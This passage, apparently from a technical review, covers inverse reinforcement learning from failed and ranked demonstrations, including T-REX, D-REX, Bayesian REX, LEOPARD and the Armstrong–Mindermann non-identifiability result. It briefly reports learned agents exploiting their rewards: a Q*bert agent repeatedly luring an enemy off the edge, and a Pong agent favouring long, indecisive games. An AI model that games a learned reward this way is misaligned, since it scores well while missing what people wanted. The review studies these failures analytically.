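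Later methods changed other parts of the design. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the weighted sum with a deep neural network, so a designer need not think of every combination of features in advance. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring failures into the Bayesian approach through inequalities, based on the conditions for a policy to be optimal, that each cut the space of reward functions in two. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises the 2016 method for not fully analysing the pattern of failures, and adds information about when things happened in each attempt. All three still need someone to separate the failures from the successes. (Such labels can also serve as the bottom of a ranking.)

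### Searching near a miss

In *Donut as I do* (2011), Grollman and Billard proposed two methods for learning from failures alone, both designed to avoid repeating the person's mistakes. Their longer article, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), argues that a failed attempt also shows roughly what the person thinks success looks like, so the robot should search nearby. The variation between attempts suggests how widely to search.

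A person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand and fails. The robot records the arm's position and velocity at each moment and fits a mixture of bell curves to them, which gives a range of likely velocities for any position. If the demonstrations had succeeded, the robot could use the average velocity. But if the task is throwing, for example, and one throw was too weak and another too strong, the average may also be wrong, and the robot would keep repeating it.

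Grollman and Billard therefore replace each bell curve with a "donut", which is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrow one with the same centre:

D(*x*) = 2N(*x*; μ, Σ/*a*²) − N(*x*; μ, Σ/*b*²), with *a* < *b*

Here μ is the centre of the original curve and Σ is its spread. The new curve has a dip at the velocity the person used and a peak on either side. The dip gets deeper as the person's attempts vary more. It disappears where the attempts were nearly identical, so the robot copies them, and its bottom reaches zero where they differed a lot, so the robot tries something else. This assumes that people vary most in the parts they are unsure about. After each failed trial, the robot adds its own movement to the data and tries again.

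Members of the laboratory taught the robot two tasks, giving it two failed demonstrations each time. The first task was to flip a foam block from the edge of a table so that it stood on end. The robot couldn't lift the block all the way, and pushing too hard would topple it. The second was to launch a ball from a catapult into a basket. Without having its attempts scored, the robot flipped the block after an average of 4.2 trials, over 10 sets of demonstrations, and got the ball into the basket after an average of 6.7, over 3 sets.

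The researchers then scored each trial and compared the method with PoWER, an algorithm that averages earlier attempts, weighted by their scores, and adds random variation.

| | Trials to flip the block | Trials to hit the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut method | 4.30 | 7.67 |
| PoWER | 4.60 | 11.00 |
| People | 5.2 | 3.50 |

Grollman and Billard acknowledge that the differences between the two methods' averages may not be significant, though the donut method was far more consistent. It did no better with scores than without them, which suggests that the failed attempts alone provided enough information for tasks this simple.

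They were much less useful for harder tasks. In a simulated game of mini-golf, a player chose the ball's position, the speed of the shot and its angle. A more abstract version had only one correct setting. Six people tried until they succeeded, and the researchers gave a program their failed attempts. In one of the difficult cases, they compared several ways of searching, including these three:

| Person | Around all the attempts | The same, with dips at the failures | Around the last attempt |
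|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| G | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| M | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| K | 446 | 135 | 51 |
| J | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| D | 147 | 80 | 45 |

The figures are the average number of trials before the program succeeded. Avoiding the known failures helped with four people, once by only a single trial, but made the search 21 times longer with another. Searching near the person's last failure was the best of the three methods for four of the six people. People evidently improve as they try, so the order of their failures contains additional information. The program also had trouble interpreting clusters of similar attempts. A person may make them because she thinks success is close, or she may already have tried everything in that area, in which case the program should look elsewhere.

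Some evidence suggests that failed demonstrations are useful because of what the person was aiming for, not only because they show what to avoid. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard taught a robot to play ping-pong from failed human demonstrations. The robot learned faster from these than from a random strategy, especially when it had more settings to adjust. Random attempts can also show what doesn't work, so the most likely explanation is that people's failures were closer to success.

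None of these robots worked out what the task was, though. They kept trying until they succeeded, so somebody or something else had to recognise success. The 2011 work also needs a person who already knows the goal because, as Brown and colleagues note, someone must label the demonstrations as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it.

### Goals that nobody reached

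A learner can infer the goal itself only if it has a model of how people fail. Bad plans, like clumsy movements, can reveal a goal. Suppose a woman carries a chair to a cupboard, climbs on it and finds that she still can't reach the top shelf. She may have wanted the biscuit tin on that shelf, which she could reach only with the ladder from the garage. Or she may have wanted a bowl from the bottom shelf, which she could have reached from the floor.

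A perfect planner would not fetch the chair under either goal. Suppose the trip reduces her return by 6 units whichever goal she has, and her only alternative is to skip it. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 then gives the trip a probability of about 0.0025 under both goals, so the learner learns nothing about which goal she has from seeing it.

People often plan a step or two, act, and then plan again. Someone who plans this way may see that a chair would bring her closer to the tin without checking that the chair is high enough. Suppose she would fetch the chair 30% of the time if she wanted the tin, but only 1% if she wanted the bowl. If the learner starts from even odds and sees her fetch the chair, it can be 97% sure that she wants the tin. This depends on the learner being roughly right about how far ahead she plans.

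Young children also seem able to infer what someone was trying to do from a failed attempt. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do something with an object. In one task, very like the cup and the hook, the adult tried three times to put a rubber loop over a prong, and each time the loop missed and fell to the table. The other objects included a toy dumbbell that came apart and a string of beads that fitted into a cylinder.

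The children then had 20 seconds with each object. Those who had seen only failures completed the intended act as often as those who had seen it done properly. Children in the control groups did so less often, including those who had watched the adult handle the objects with no particular goal. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with two pincers pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off one end, as the adult's hand had. Children who watched the device were less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than those who watched a person. Meltzoff concluded that the children were responding to what the adult meant to do.

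Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) dispute this in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. They accept that the behaviour occurs; other researchers had reproduced it in 18-month-olds in 1999, though 12-month-olds seldom completed the acts. But they object that a failed attempt also provides information about the objects. When the adult failed to put the beads into the cylinder, the beads crossed its rim each time, whereas in the control condition they fell beside the cylinder without touching it. A child might put the beads in simply because seeing them at the rim gave her the idea.

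Huang and colleagues compared children who had watched a failed or full demonstration with two other groups. In one, a screen hid the adult's actions, and the children saw only the objects before and after. In the other, the children saw the relevant parts touching, but neither a success nor a failed attempt. Over the full 20-second response period, both groups completed as many of the target acts as the children who had watched a failed or full demonstration. When the researchers counted only each child's first action, the full demonstration produced more completed acts.

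The screen condition is a weak objection, because those children had seen the finished result. The children who saw only the parts touching pose a stronger one, because nobody had shown them a goal. But with only 40 children across four conditions, the first experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. The objection also doesn't explain the results with the mechanical pincers well, since the pincers moved the dumbbell much as the adult had. However, that comparison used a single toy, and children may just have found the machine strange.

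Huang and colleagues' explanation would also apply to a machine. A cup lying below a hook suggests hanging it up, even to someone who never saw the woman. In the calculation, this knowledge belongs in the starting probabilities, which already made the hook about 50 times as likely as the floor. A learner could often find the right goal by knowing what people usually do with cups. It would do worst when a person wants something unusual, which is also when the details of the attempt matter most.

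### Using failures without inferring values

A robot can also benefit from failed demonstrations without working out what anyone wanted. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) considers tasks in which the learner gets almost no reward until it succeeds. Wu and Cao train a program to measure how different the learner's behaviour is from recorded failures, and use the difference as an extra reward, which gives the learner some guidance on every attempt. Such a reward would be a very poor account of what a person values, since behaviour can differ from a failure in many useless ways.

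*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes Cago, a system that uses demonstrations as a source of practice goals. Cago counts how often the robot has come close to each point in a demonstration, and finds the last point the robot has reached at least, say, 100 times. It then picks a goal near that point, usually within a tenth of the demonstration's length. The robot tries to reach the goal and explores from there. As the robot improves, the goals move towards the end of the demonstration.

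Demonstrations for this purpose don't have to be good. After training on an expert's demonstrations, the robot removed a nut from a peg in 80% of simulated attempts. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the expert's actions with random ones, its success rate rose to 96%. They suggest that the resulting detours exposed the robot to more of its surroundings. On a task that involved pushing a bottle with a stick, however, the rate fell from 99% to 96%.

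Duan and colleagues also disturbed the expert's actions enough to make 30% or 50% of the demonstrations fail. Cago still performed well, while four other methods got much worse. A failed attempt can still pass through many places that a robot needs to learn to reach. The researchers attribute Cago's robustness partly to its neither imitating the demonstrations nor inferring a reward function from them. To choose a final goal in a new situation, Cago uses a separate predictor trained only on demonstrations that received a success signal from the environment, so it didn't have to infer the goal from the failures.

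## What ranking demonstrations adds and what it leaves out

Labeling demonstrations as successes or failures sorts them into two groups. A ranking also separates better successes from worse ones and near misses from complete failures. A learner can then look for a reward function that reproduces the order, without working out what each person was trying to do.

Suppose three people carry tea across a room. One takes six steps on the rug, one takes four and one takes two, and the walks are otherwise alike. Someone who cares about the rug ranks the walk with the fewest steps on it first and the walk with the most last. A learner that matches the average demonstration would take four steps on the rug. One that learns from the ranking would infer that each step on the rug is bad and plan a walk with none, even though nobody demonstrated such a walk.

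### The pairwise loss

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced in their 2019 work on suboptimal demonstrations, turns this idea into a calculation. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the learned return J(*d*) of a demonstration *d* is the sum of these rewards. T-REX treats each comparison as a Boltzmann choice between two demonstrations, with β = 1:

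P(*b* ranks above *a*) = exp(J(*b*)) / (exp(J(*a*)) + exp(J(*b*)))

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these terms. The learner wants the reward function that makes the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(J(*a*) − J(*b*))), where the sum runs over every pair in which *b* ranks above *a*

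A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the learned returns are 2 for the better demonstration and 1 for the worse, and 1.31 if those returns are swapped. Training on a pair raises the reward for whatever the better demonstration contains more of and lowers it for whatever the worse one contains more of. The all-zero reward function, which fits any single demonstration perfectly, does badly on ranked pairs because it gives each one a loss of 0.69.

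The Boltzmann formula now describes the person who ranks the demonstrations rather than the person who carries the tea. The learner doesn't have to explain why the demonstrators made mistakes or solve the task again for every reward function it considers.

Extrapolating from a ranking can take the learner beyond the best demonstration, but it can also take it too far, because a ranking shows the direction of improvement but not where improvement stops. For example, if people rank carrying a full mug at a brisk walk above carrying it at a slow one, the learner may infer that running with it is better still.

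### Games and simulated robots

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations of each from partly trained programs. They ranked the demonstrations by true score but hid the on-screen score from the learner. In seven games, a program trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

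A high score doesn't always show that the program learned what the demonstrators wanted. In Q\*bert, the program scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. None of the demonstrations included this trick, and the learned reward function predicted true scores poorly in that game. In Pong, the program did slightly better than the best demonstration with a reward function that favoured long games in which neither side won clearly.

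The researchers also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. On two of them, it outperformed the demonstrations at every quality level tested. On the third, a four-legged robot, it did worse than the demonstrator at one of two levels.

T-REX worked even with fairly inaccurate rankings. In tests with a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their judgements matched the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked about as well on most of the robot tests when the researchers ranked demonstrations by date, assuming that a demonstrator who is still learning improves. Ranking a practising person's demonstrations this way takes no extra effort, but the assumption would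 be wrong for someone who was getting tired.

### Making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) produces rankings without a human ranker. Its method, D-REX, copies the demonstrator with behavioural cloning, then runs the copy many times, replacing varying shares ε of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above those with more, and T-REX learns a reward function from this ranking. T-REX tends to raise the reward for features that are more common in the less noisy runs and can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) does the same inside a learned simulation of the task, and also ranks the real demonstrations above every run of the copy.

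D-REX assumes that the copy is clearly better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance did fall fairly steadily as noise increased. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, including one robot task where the return rose from 188 to 973. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

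Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner must outperform the demonstrator. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1:

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > *m* + 2*e*/(1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. On the right, *e* is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and *m* measures how much the features the learner encounters differ from those encountered under optimal behaviour. If γ is 0.9 and *e* is 0.05, the demonstrator must fall short by more than 1 even when *m* is zero. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain when the demonstrator is poor. In practice nobody can check it, because *e* depends on the true reward function.

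D-REX can't learn from a demonstrator who does as badly as a random mover, because adding noise doesn't make the performance any worse. Even when both assumptions hold, the learner can still get a value backwards. Suppose the tea carrier dislikes stepping on the rug, and each step lowers her reward by 2, but she crosses it every time out of habit. Without added noise, the copy always delivers the tea, worth 20, and takes three steps on the rug. With heavy noise, it wanders, delivers the tea in 40% of runs and averages one step on the rug. If nothing else affects the reward, the clean runs average 14 and the noisy ones 6, so the ranking is correct.

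But the clean runs contain more steps on the rug as well as more deliveries. A learner that starts with neutral rewards for both will raise both, and infer that she likes walking on the rug. D-REX interprets her habit as a preference, much as a method that assumes optimal behaviour would. It can improve on random slips, but it cannot detect a systematic error that noise happens to reduce.

### Ranked bad demonstrations against good ones

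Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared what a learner gains from ranked bad demonstrations and from good ones in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020). Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the pairwise formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so it produces a probability distribution over reward functions, while T-REX produces a single reward function. They tested it on 100 random six-by-six grids with four features that might matter. The bad demonstrations were random walks, which the researchers ranked by the true reward function. The table shows the average return the learner's policy lost for different numbers of demonstrations.

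| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, suboptimal and ranked | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, suboptimal | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal ranked above random | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Ranked random walks were as useful as optimal behaviour when there were ten or more demonstrations, but far less useful when there were only two, because two ranked demonstrations give only one constraint. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights must give the better walk a higher total than the worse one, which rules out half of the possible weights. An optimal walk supports many more comparisons, because the person passed over three other moves at each of up to 20 steps.

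Adding demonstrations to a ranking also produces fewer new constraints than new pairs. Thirty ranked walks form 435 pairs, but if the order has no errors, the 29 comparisons between adjacent walks imply the rest.

The third row of the table makes ranking look better than it should, because Bayesian IRL assumed a β of 50, meaning almost perfect choices, but was given random walks. With a β of zero, it would rightly have learned nothing from them. All the information in the second row therefore came from the ranking, which came from the true reward function. The experiment is good evidence that a ranker's values can be recovered from a ranking of almost any varied behaviour, but not that bad demonstrations reveal what the demonstrator values.

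A full ranking also led to better results than labels of good and bad. The researchers gave 20 demonstrations to a version of Bayesian IRL that can use such labels, marking those at the top of the ranking good and those at the bottom bad. Its smallest loss was 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

Because Bayesian REX considers many possible reward functions, it can show where a ranking leaves the reward uncertain. In the game Beam Rider, better players survived longer, so the ranking couldn't fully separate playing well from lasting a long time. A program that did nothing survived until the game timed out, with a score of zero. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four programs that played. But the predictions for it varied enormously, with a fifth percentile of −1,557, which revealed the problem.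 In Seaquest, even the cautious estimate for doing nothing was high, so there was no such warning. Brown and colleagues fixed the error by adding one ranked demonstration of a player doing nothing.

### Ranking people against the learner

LEOPARD is a 2025 method from Brown and colleagues, a different team led by a different Brown, for learning from good demonstrations, bad demonstrations and comparisons together. It represents all of them as partial orderings, in which some pairs have an order and others don't. Each item *d* in an ordering counts as a Boltzmann choice of *d* over everything below it:

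P(*d*) = exp(β*R*(*d*)) / (exp(β*R*(*d*)) + Σ exp(β*R*(*d′*))), where the sum runs over every *d′* that ranks below *d*

The learner multiplies these probabilities together. LEOPARD places demonstrations on a common scale by ranking the positive ones above the learner's own attempts and the negative ones below them. If a teacher has ranked the demonstrations within either group, LEOPARD uses that order too. The learner fits a reward function, practises with it, adds its new attempts to the ordering and refits the function.

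Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss falls below log 2, the learned reward function agrees with every comparison in the orderings. Some simpler formulas lack this property. Suppose the learner currently does A, and a teacher demonstrates B, which is better, and C, which is better still. A formula that only requires the demonstrations as a group to score higher than A might give C a high reward but rank B below A. If the learner has to pass through something like B on the way to C, it may never reach C.

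Ranking demonstrations against the learner's attempts works only while the rankings remain correct. If the learner does better than a positive demonstration, LEOPARD still ranks the learner's new behaviour below that demonstration. The opposite problem arose in the Cliff Walking experiment. The learner's attempts there could easily be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so the researchers had to drop the rule that ranked the attempts higher.

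They tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments with synthetic feedback, averaging 16 runs. These are the final returns under the true reward function, and higher is better:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and positive | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
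| Positive and negative | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture was best in every environment. The article's text says the full mixture did best on Cliff Walking, but according to the reported numbers, positive and negative demonstrations without comparisons did best. In Half Cheetah and Ant, including negative demonstrations made the results much worse. However, the researchers kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, so each negative demonstration replaced a positive one. The results therefore suggest that negative demonstrations are often less useful than positive ones, but don't show that they are useless or harmful.

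They also provide little evidence about people who try and fail. The negative demonstrations came from programs trained to minimize return, so they show skilled pursuit of the opposite goal, as most of the failures did in the 2016 work on learning from failure.

### What an order leaves out

A ranking places each demonstration on a single scale and doesn't record what the demonstrator was trying to do. To test Bayesian REX, the researchers recorded two games of Beam Rider. In one, the player tried but did badly. In the other, the player only pretended to try, moving and shooting while avoiding the enemies. The games scored 396 and 176, and Bayesian REX ranked them correctly, with predicted returns of 10.7 and 8.4. But the predicted returns don't show that the first player wanted to hit the enemies and the second wanted to miss them.

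A ranking also omits the options that a person passed over. The tea carrier's detour returned 13 when it took seven steps and 5 when it took fifteen, so a ranking by return puts the longer walk second. From that order, a learner could infer that steps reduce the return. If the learner knows that she could have crossed the rug in four steps and assumes that she chose well, it can learn more about the rug from the longer walk, even though that walk ranks lower. The straight route would have returned 16 − 3*c*, where *c* is the penalty for each step on the rug. The longer detour therefore implies that *c* is at least 3.67, while the shorter one implies only that it is at least 1.

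Finally, a ranking doesn't record why an attempt went badly. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which a person can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is the better decision because it is worth 0.5 on average. If people rank the outcomes by return, a won gamble comes first, the safe action second and a lost gamble last. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, but then the safe action would be the better decision. A learner that sees only this ranking, without ranking errors that might reveal the size of the differences, can't tell which action to take.

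The alternative is to rank by regret, which measures how much expected return each decision gave up:

regret = Σ [V(*s*) − Q(*s*, *a*)], summed over the steps of the demonstration

V(*s*) is the highest expected return available from state *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the highest available after taking action *a* there. When the prize is 11, the gamble has a regret of zero whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. The probability that the Boltzmann formula ranks the lost gamble above the safe action is less than 1 in 20,000 if the formula uses return and 0.62 if it uses regret.

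Suppose a person carrying tea steps on a wet tile and slips. When a learner infers her reward function from her actions, the slip cancels out of the likelihood ratio because its probability is the same under every candidate reward function. When the learner uses a ranking by return, the slip can lower the walk's rank, and the learner will then lower its estimate of the reward for whatever else she did on that walk.

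Return and regret give the same probabilities when chance plays no part and both demonstrations begin in the same state and run to the end of the task. T-REX usually trains on short fragments, so the two probabilities can differ even without chance. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one fragment shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher return so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

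Comparing fragments of equal length by return also doesn't detect a constant added to the reward for every step, because it raises both totals by the same amount. But adding a constant may completely change the best behaviour. A person who loses 1 per step wants to reach the goal quickly, but if they gained 1 per step, they would want to avoid reaching it. This may partly explain why T-REX came to favour long games of Pong.

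Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned a simple delivery game, and found that regret predicted their answers better than return did. The game involved no chance, so the result doesn't show whether people forgive bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Ranking by regret also requires the ranker to recognise good decisions and the learner to estimate the best achievable return under each reward function it considers, a step that T-REX avoids.

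### What a ranking supplies

A learner can use a ranking to find out which behaviour is preferred, even when it knows almost nothing about how the demonstrators make mistakes. Suppose most drivers take a wrong turning because they don't look far enough ahead. If someone ranks the few who drove straight on above the rest, a learner can infer that the turning is bad without a rationality coefficient, a suboptimality bound or a theory of short-sightedness. This only works if the demonstrations differ, because if every driver takes the turning, no ranking of their drives can reveal that it was a mistake. An incomplete ranking can also mislead, as the earlier example with three actions showed.

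Ranking lets the learner rely on information from the ranker instead of knowledge about the demonstrator. This often helps, because many people can recognise good driving or tray-carrying better than they can drive or carry a tray well. But the ranker can also make systematic errors, and these will recur if the same person ranks more demonstrations. Most of the experiments above avoided this problem by ranking demonstrations with the true reward function.

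A learner can use both kinds of evidence together. If the tea carrier ranks her own walks, the learner can multiply the likelihood of her ranking by the likelihood of the routes she chose, as long as the errors in one are independent of the errors in the other. The errors may not be independent, because someone who crosses the rug without noticing it may also overlook it when she ranks the walk.

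## Inferring competence and reward together

Failure labels, rankings and suboptimality bounds all come from someone who knows something about how good the demonstrations are. Often a learner has only the recordings, and must use them to infer both what a person values and how well she pursues it.

### Strong preferences or careful choices

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between tea and coffee. Under the Boltzmann formula, her choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. If she picks tea 88% of the time, the product is 2. The difference could be 1 with a β of 2, 2 with a β of 1, or 20 with a β of 0.1. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves her choice probabilities the same on every menu, so watching her for longer doesn't show which combination is right.

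A robot that serves only one person doesn't need to know that person's β, because rescaling a reward function doesn't change which option is best. But suppose the robot can make only one pot for two people, Ann, who picks tea 88% of the time, and Ben, who picks coffee 73% of the time. If both have a β of 1, tea is worth 2 more to Ann and coffee is worth 1 more to Ben, so tea gives the higher total. If Ben is careless and his β is only 0.25, coffee is worth 4 more to him, and the robot should make coffee.

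If the learner knows that two people share a reward function, it can compare how careful they are. If Ann picks tea 88% of the time and Ben picks it 73% of the time, her β must be twice his. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies this idea to experts who compare pairs of behaviours. Each expert has an unknown trust level, which plays the role of β. When two experts have judged the same comparisons, the learner can infer their trust levels relative to each other, but the overall scale remains unknown.

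The sign of β is also unknown. A β of −2 and a difference of −1 multiply to 2 as well, which describes someone who prefers coffee but usually picks the drink she likes less. A person who has mixed up two buttons behaves this way. If Ann and Ben share a reward function and usually pick different drinks, one of them is usually picking the drink they like less, but we can't tell which one from their choices.

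### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy is *p*(*R*), and the learner has to recover both *p* and *R* from it.

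Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function unless the learner makes assumptions about her planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

The tea carrier's choice between two routes is enough to show this. Suppose she always goes round the rug.

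| Planner | Reward for going round | Reward for crossing | What she does | What a robot should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (takes the better action) | 1 | 0 | Goes round | Go round |
| Anti-rational (takes the worse action) | −1 | 0 | Goes round | Cross |
| Indifferent (always goes round) | 0 | 0 | Goes round | Either |

All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, yet the first two imply opposite instructions for the robot. Any pair of a planner *p* and a reward function *R* has a counterpart with the opposite reward function that predicts the same behaviour. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* with −*R* produces the same policy as *p* with *R*.

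When the learner assumed that she chose well, watching her in other rooms narrowed down the penalty for stepping on the rug. More rooms don't help here, because the two negatives cancel in every room. The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, whatever policy a robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss. If behaviour rules out no reward function, the person may have that one.

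Anti-rational people may be rare, but an ordinary difference in belief can have the same effect. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. Only one hand could beat hers, and Bob is unlikely to have it given the cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and her choice is sensible in both cases.

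We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds. That would settle the matter if we assume she plays sensibly in that case, but this is an assumption about her planner.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational tea carrier as far-fetched. A natural way to make a learner do the same is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue in four steps that this fails:

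1. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction to produce the policy, by applying one to the other. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some useless pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy. One is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The negative of this second pair also works. All three are close to the simplest possible.
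3. The true pair and its negative are about equally simple, since turning one into the other takes two changes of sign.
4. The true pair is more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

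The first three steps have proofs if the programming language is reasonable, since a contrived language could use a single symbol for the true pair. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple way to separate values from errors.

The fourth step could be wrong. If the brain stores something like goals and then plans how to achieve them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already contain her goals and her planner. The true pair of goals and planner would then be about as simple as the useless pairs.

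The third step doesn't depend on the fourth. The negative pair isn't necessarily the longer one, which matters because ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less probable under the usual simplicity prior. A program that picks the action with the lowest number is about as long as one that picks the highest, and engineers write both kinds. The program that picks the lowest describes a rational person if the numbers are costs and an anti-rational one if they are rewards, and its length doesn't determine which they are.

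The argument still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length. It also fails if we exclude the three useless pairs by name, since a learner could use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

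### One reward function for several people

One such assumption is that several people share the same reward function *r*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses it in a method called IRLEED. Each demonstrator *i* acts on a perceived reward, *r* + ε*ᵢ*, where ε*ᵢ* is her personal bias. She chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula, with her perceived reward in place of the true one and her own rationality coefficient β*ᵢ*. The learner looks for the *r*, biases and coefficients that together make all the recordings most probable.

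In each round, the learner compares each person's behavior with what its model of her predicts. If she steps on the rug less often than predicted, the learner lowers its estimate of her perceived reward for the rug. It also uses these differences across all the people to adjust the shared reward function, giving more weight to people with a higher β. If the model of a person earns more perceived reward than she did, the learner lowers its estimate of her β.

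This alone doesn't identify the shared reward function. Suppose β is 1 for everyone and three people act as if each step on the rug were worth −1, −2 and −3. A shared value of −2 with biases of 1, 0 and −1 fits perfectly, but so does a shared value of zero with biases of −1, −2 and −3. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large biases. If the penalty is on the squares of the biases, the best shared value is the average, −2.

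Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. If the true value is −2 but everyone cares too little and acts on values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, the same calculation gives −1, half the true value. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection, that methods of this kind reward whatever demonstrators do often.

In the first experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five people in a grid world and drew their biases at random around zero. Averaged over 121 combinations of noise and bias, IRLEED did 30.3% better than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when people had large biases and acted on them consistently. The simulated people followed IRLEED's own model, and their biases tended to cancel out, so the test was about as favourable to IRLEED as possible.

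IRLEED builds on an existing method, IQ, which treats all the demonstrations as coming from one expert. In Lunar Lander, with three noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator when it could practise in the game, compared with 0.68 times for IQ.

Another experiment combined recordings of skilled humans playing two Atari games with recordings of a simulated expert. Each reported score is an average over five runs.

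| Game and method | Expert only | People only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, IQ | 754 | 179 | 755 |
| Space Invaders, IRLEED | 768 | 123 | 910 |
| Q\*bert, IQ | 8,092 | 809 | 8,182 |
| Q\*bert, IRLEED | 8,049 | 1,087 | 9,336 |

The human recordings helped IRLEED but barely helped IQ. But the recordings were poor training data mainly because their colours and timing didn't match the simulator, so we can learn little from this result about human misjudgement. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED learned better than IQ from a mixture of one expert and two weaker demonstrators, but did worse than it would have with the expert alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the learned reward function only in the grid world, and they don't prove that IRLEED recovers a better one than ordinary IRL does.

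If people share a reward function and the learner knows who gave each demonstration, the learner can therefore infer who is more careful than whom and which biases are personal. IRLEED also assumes that nobody is anti-rational, since it doesn't allow a negative β.

### Practice tasks with known rewards

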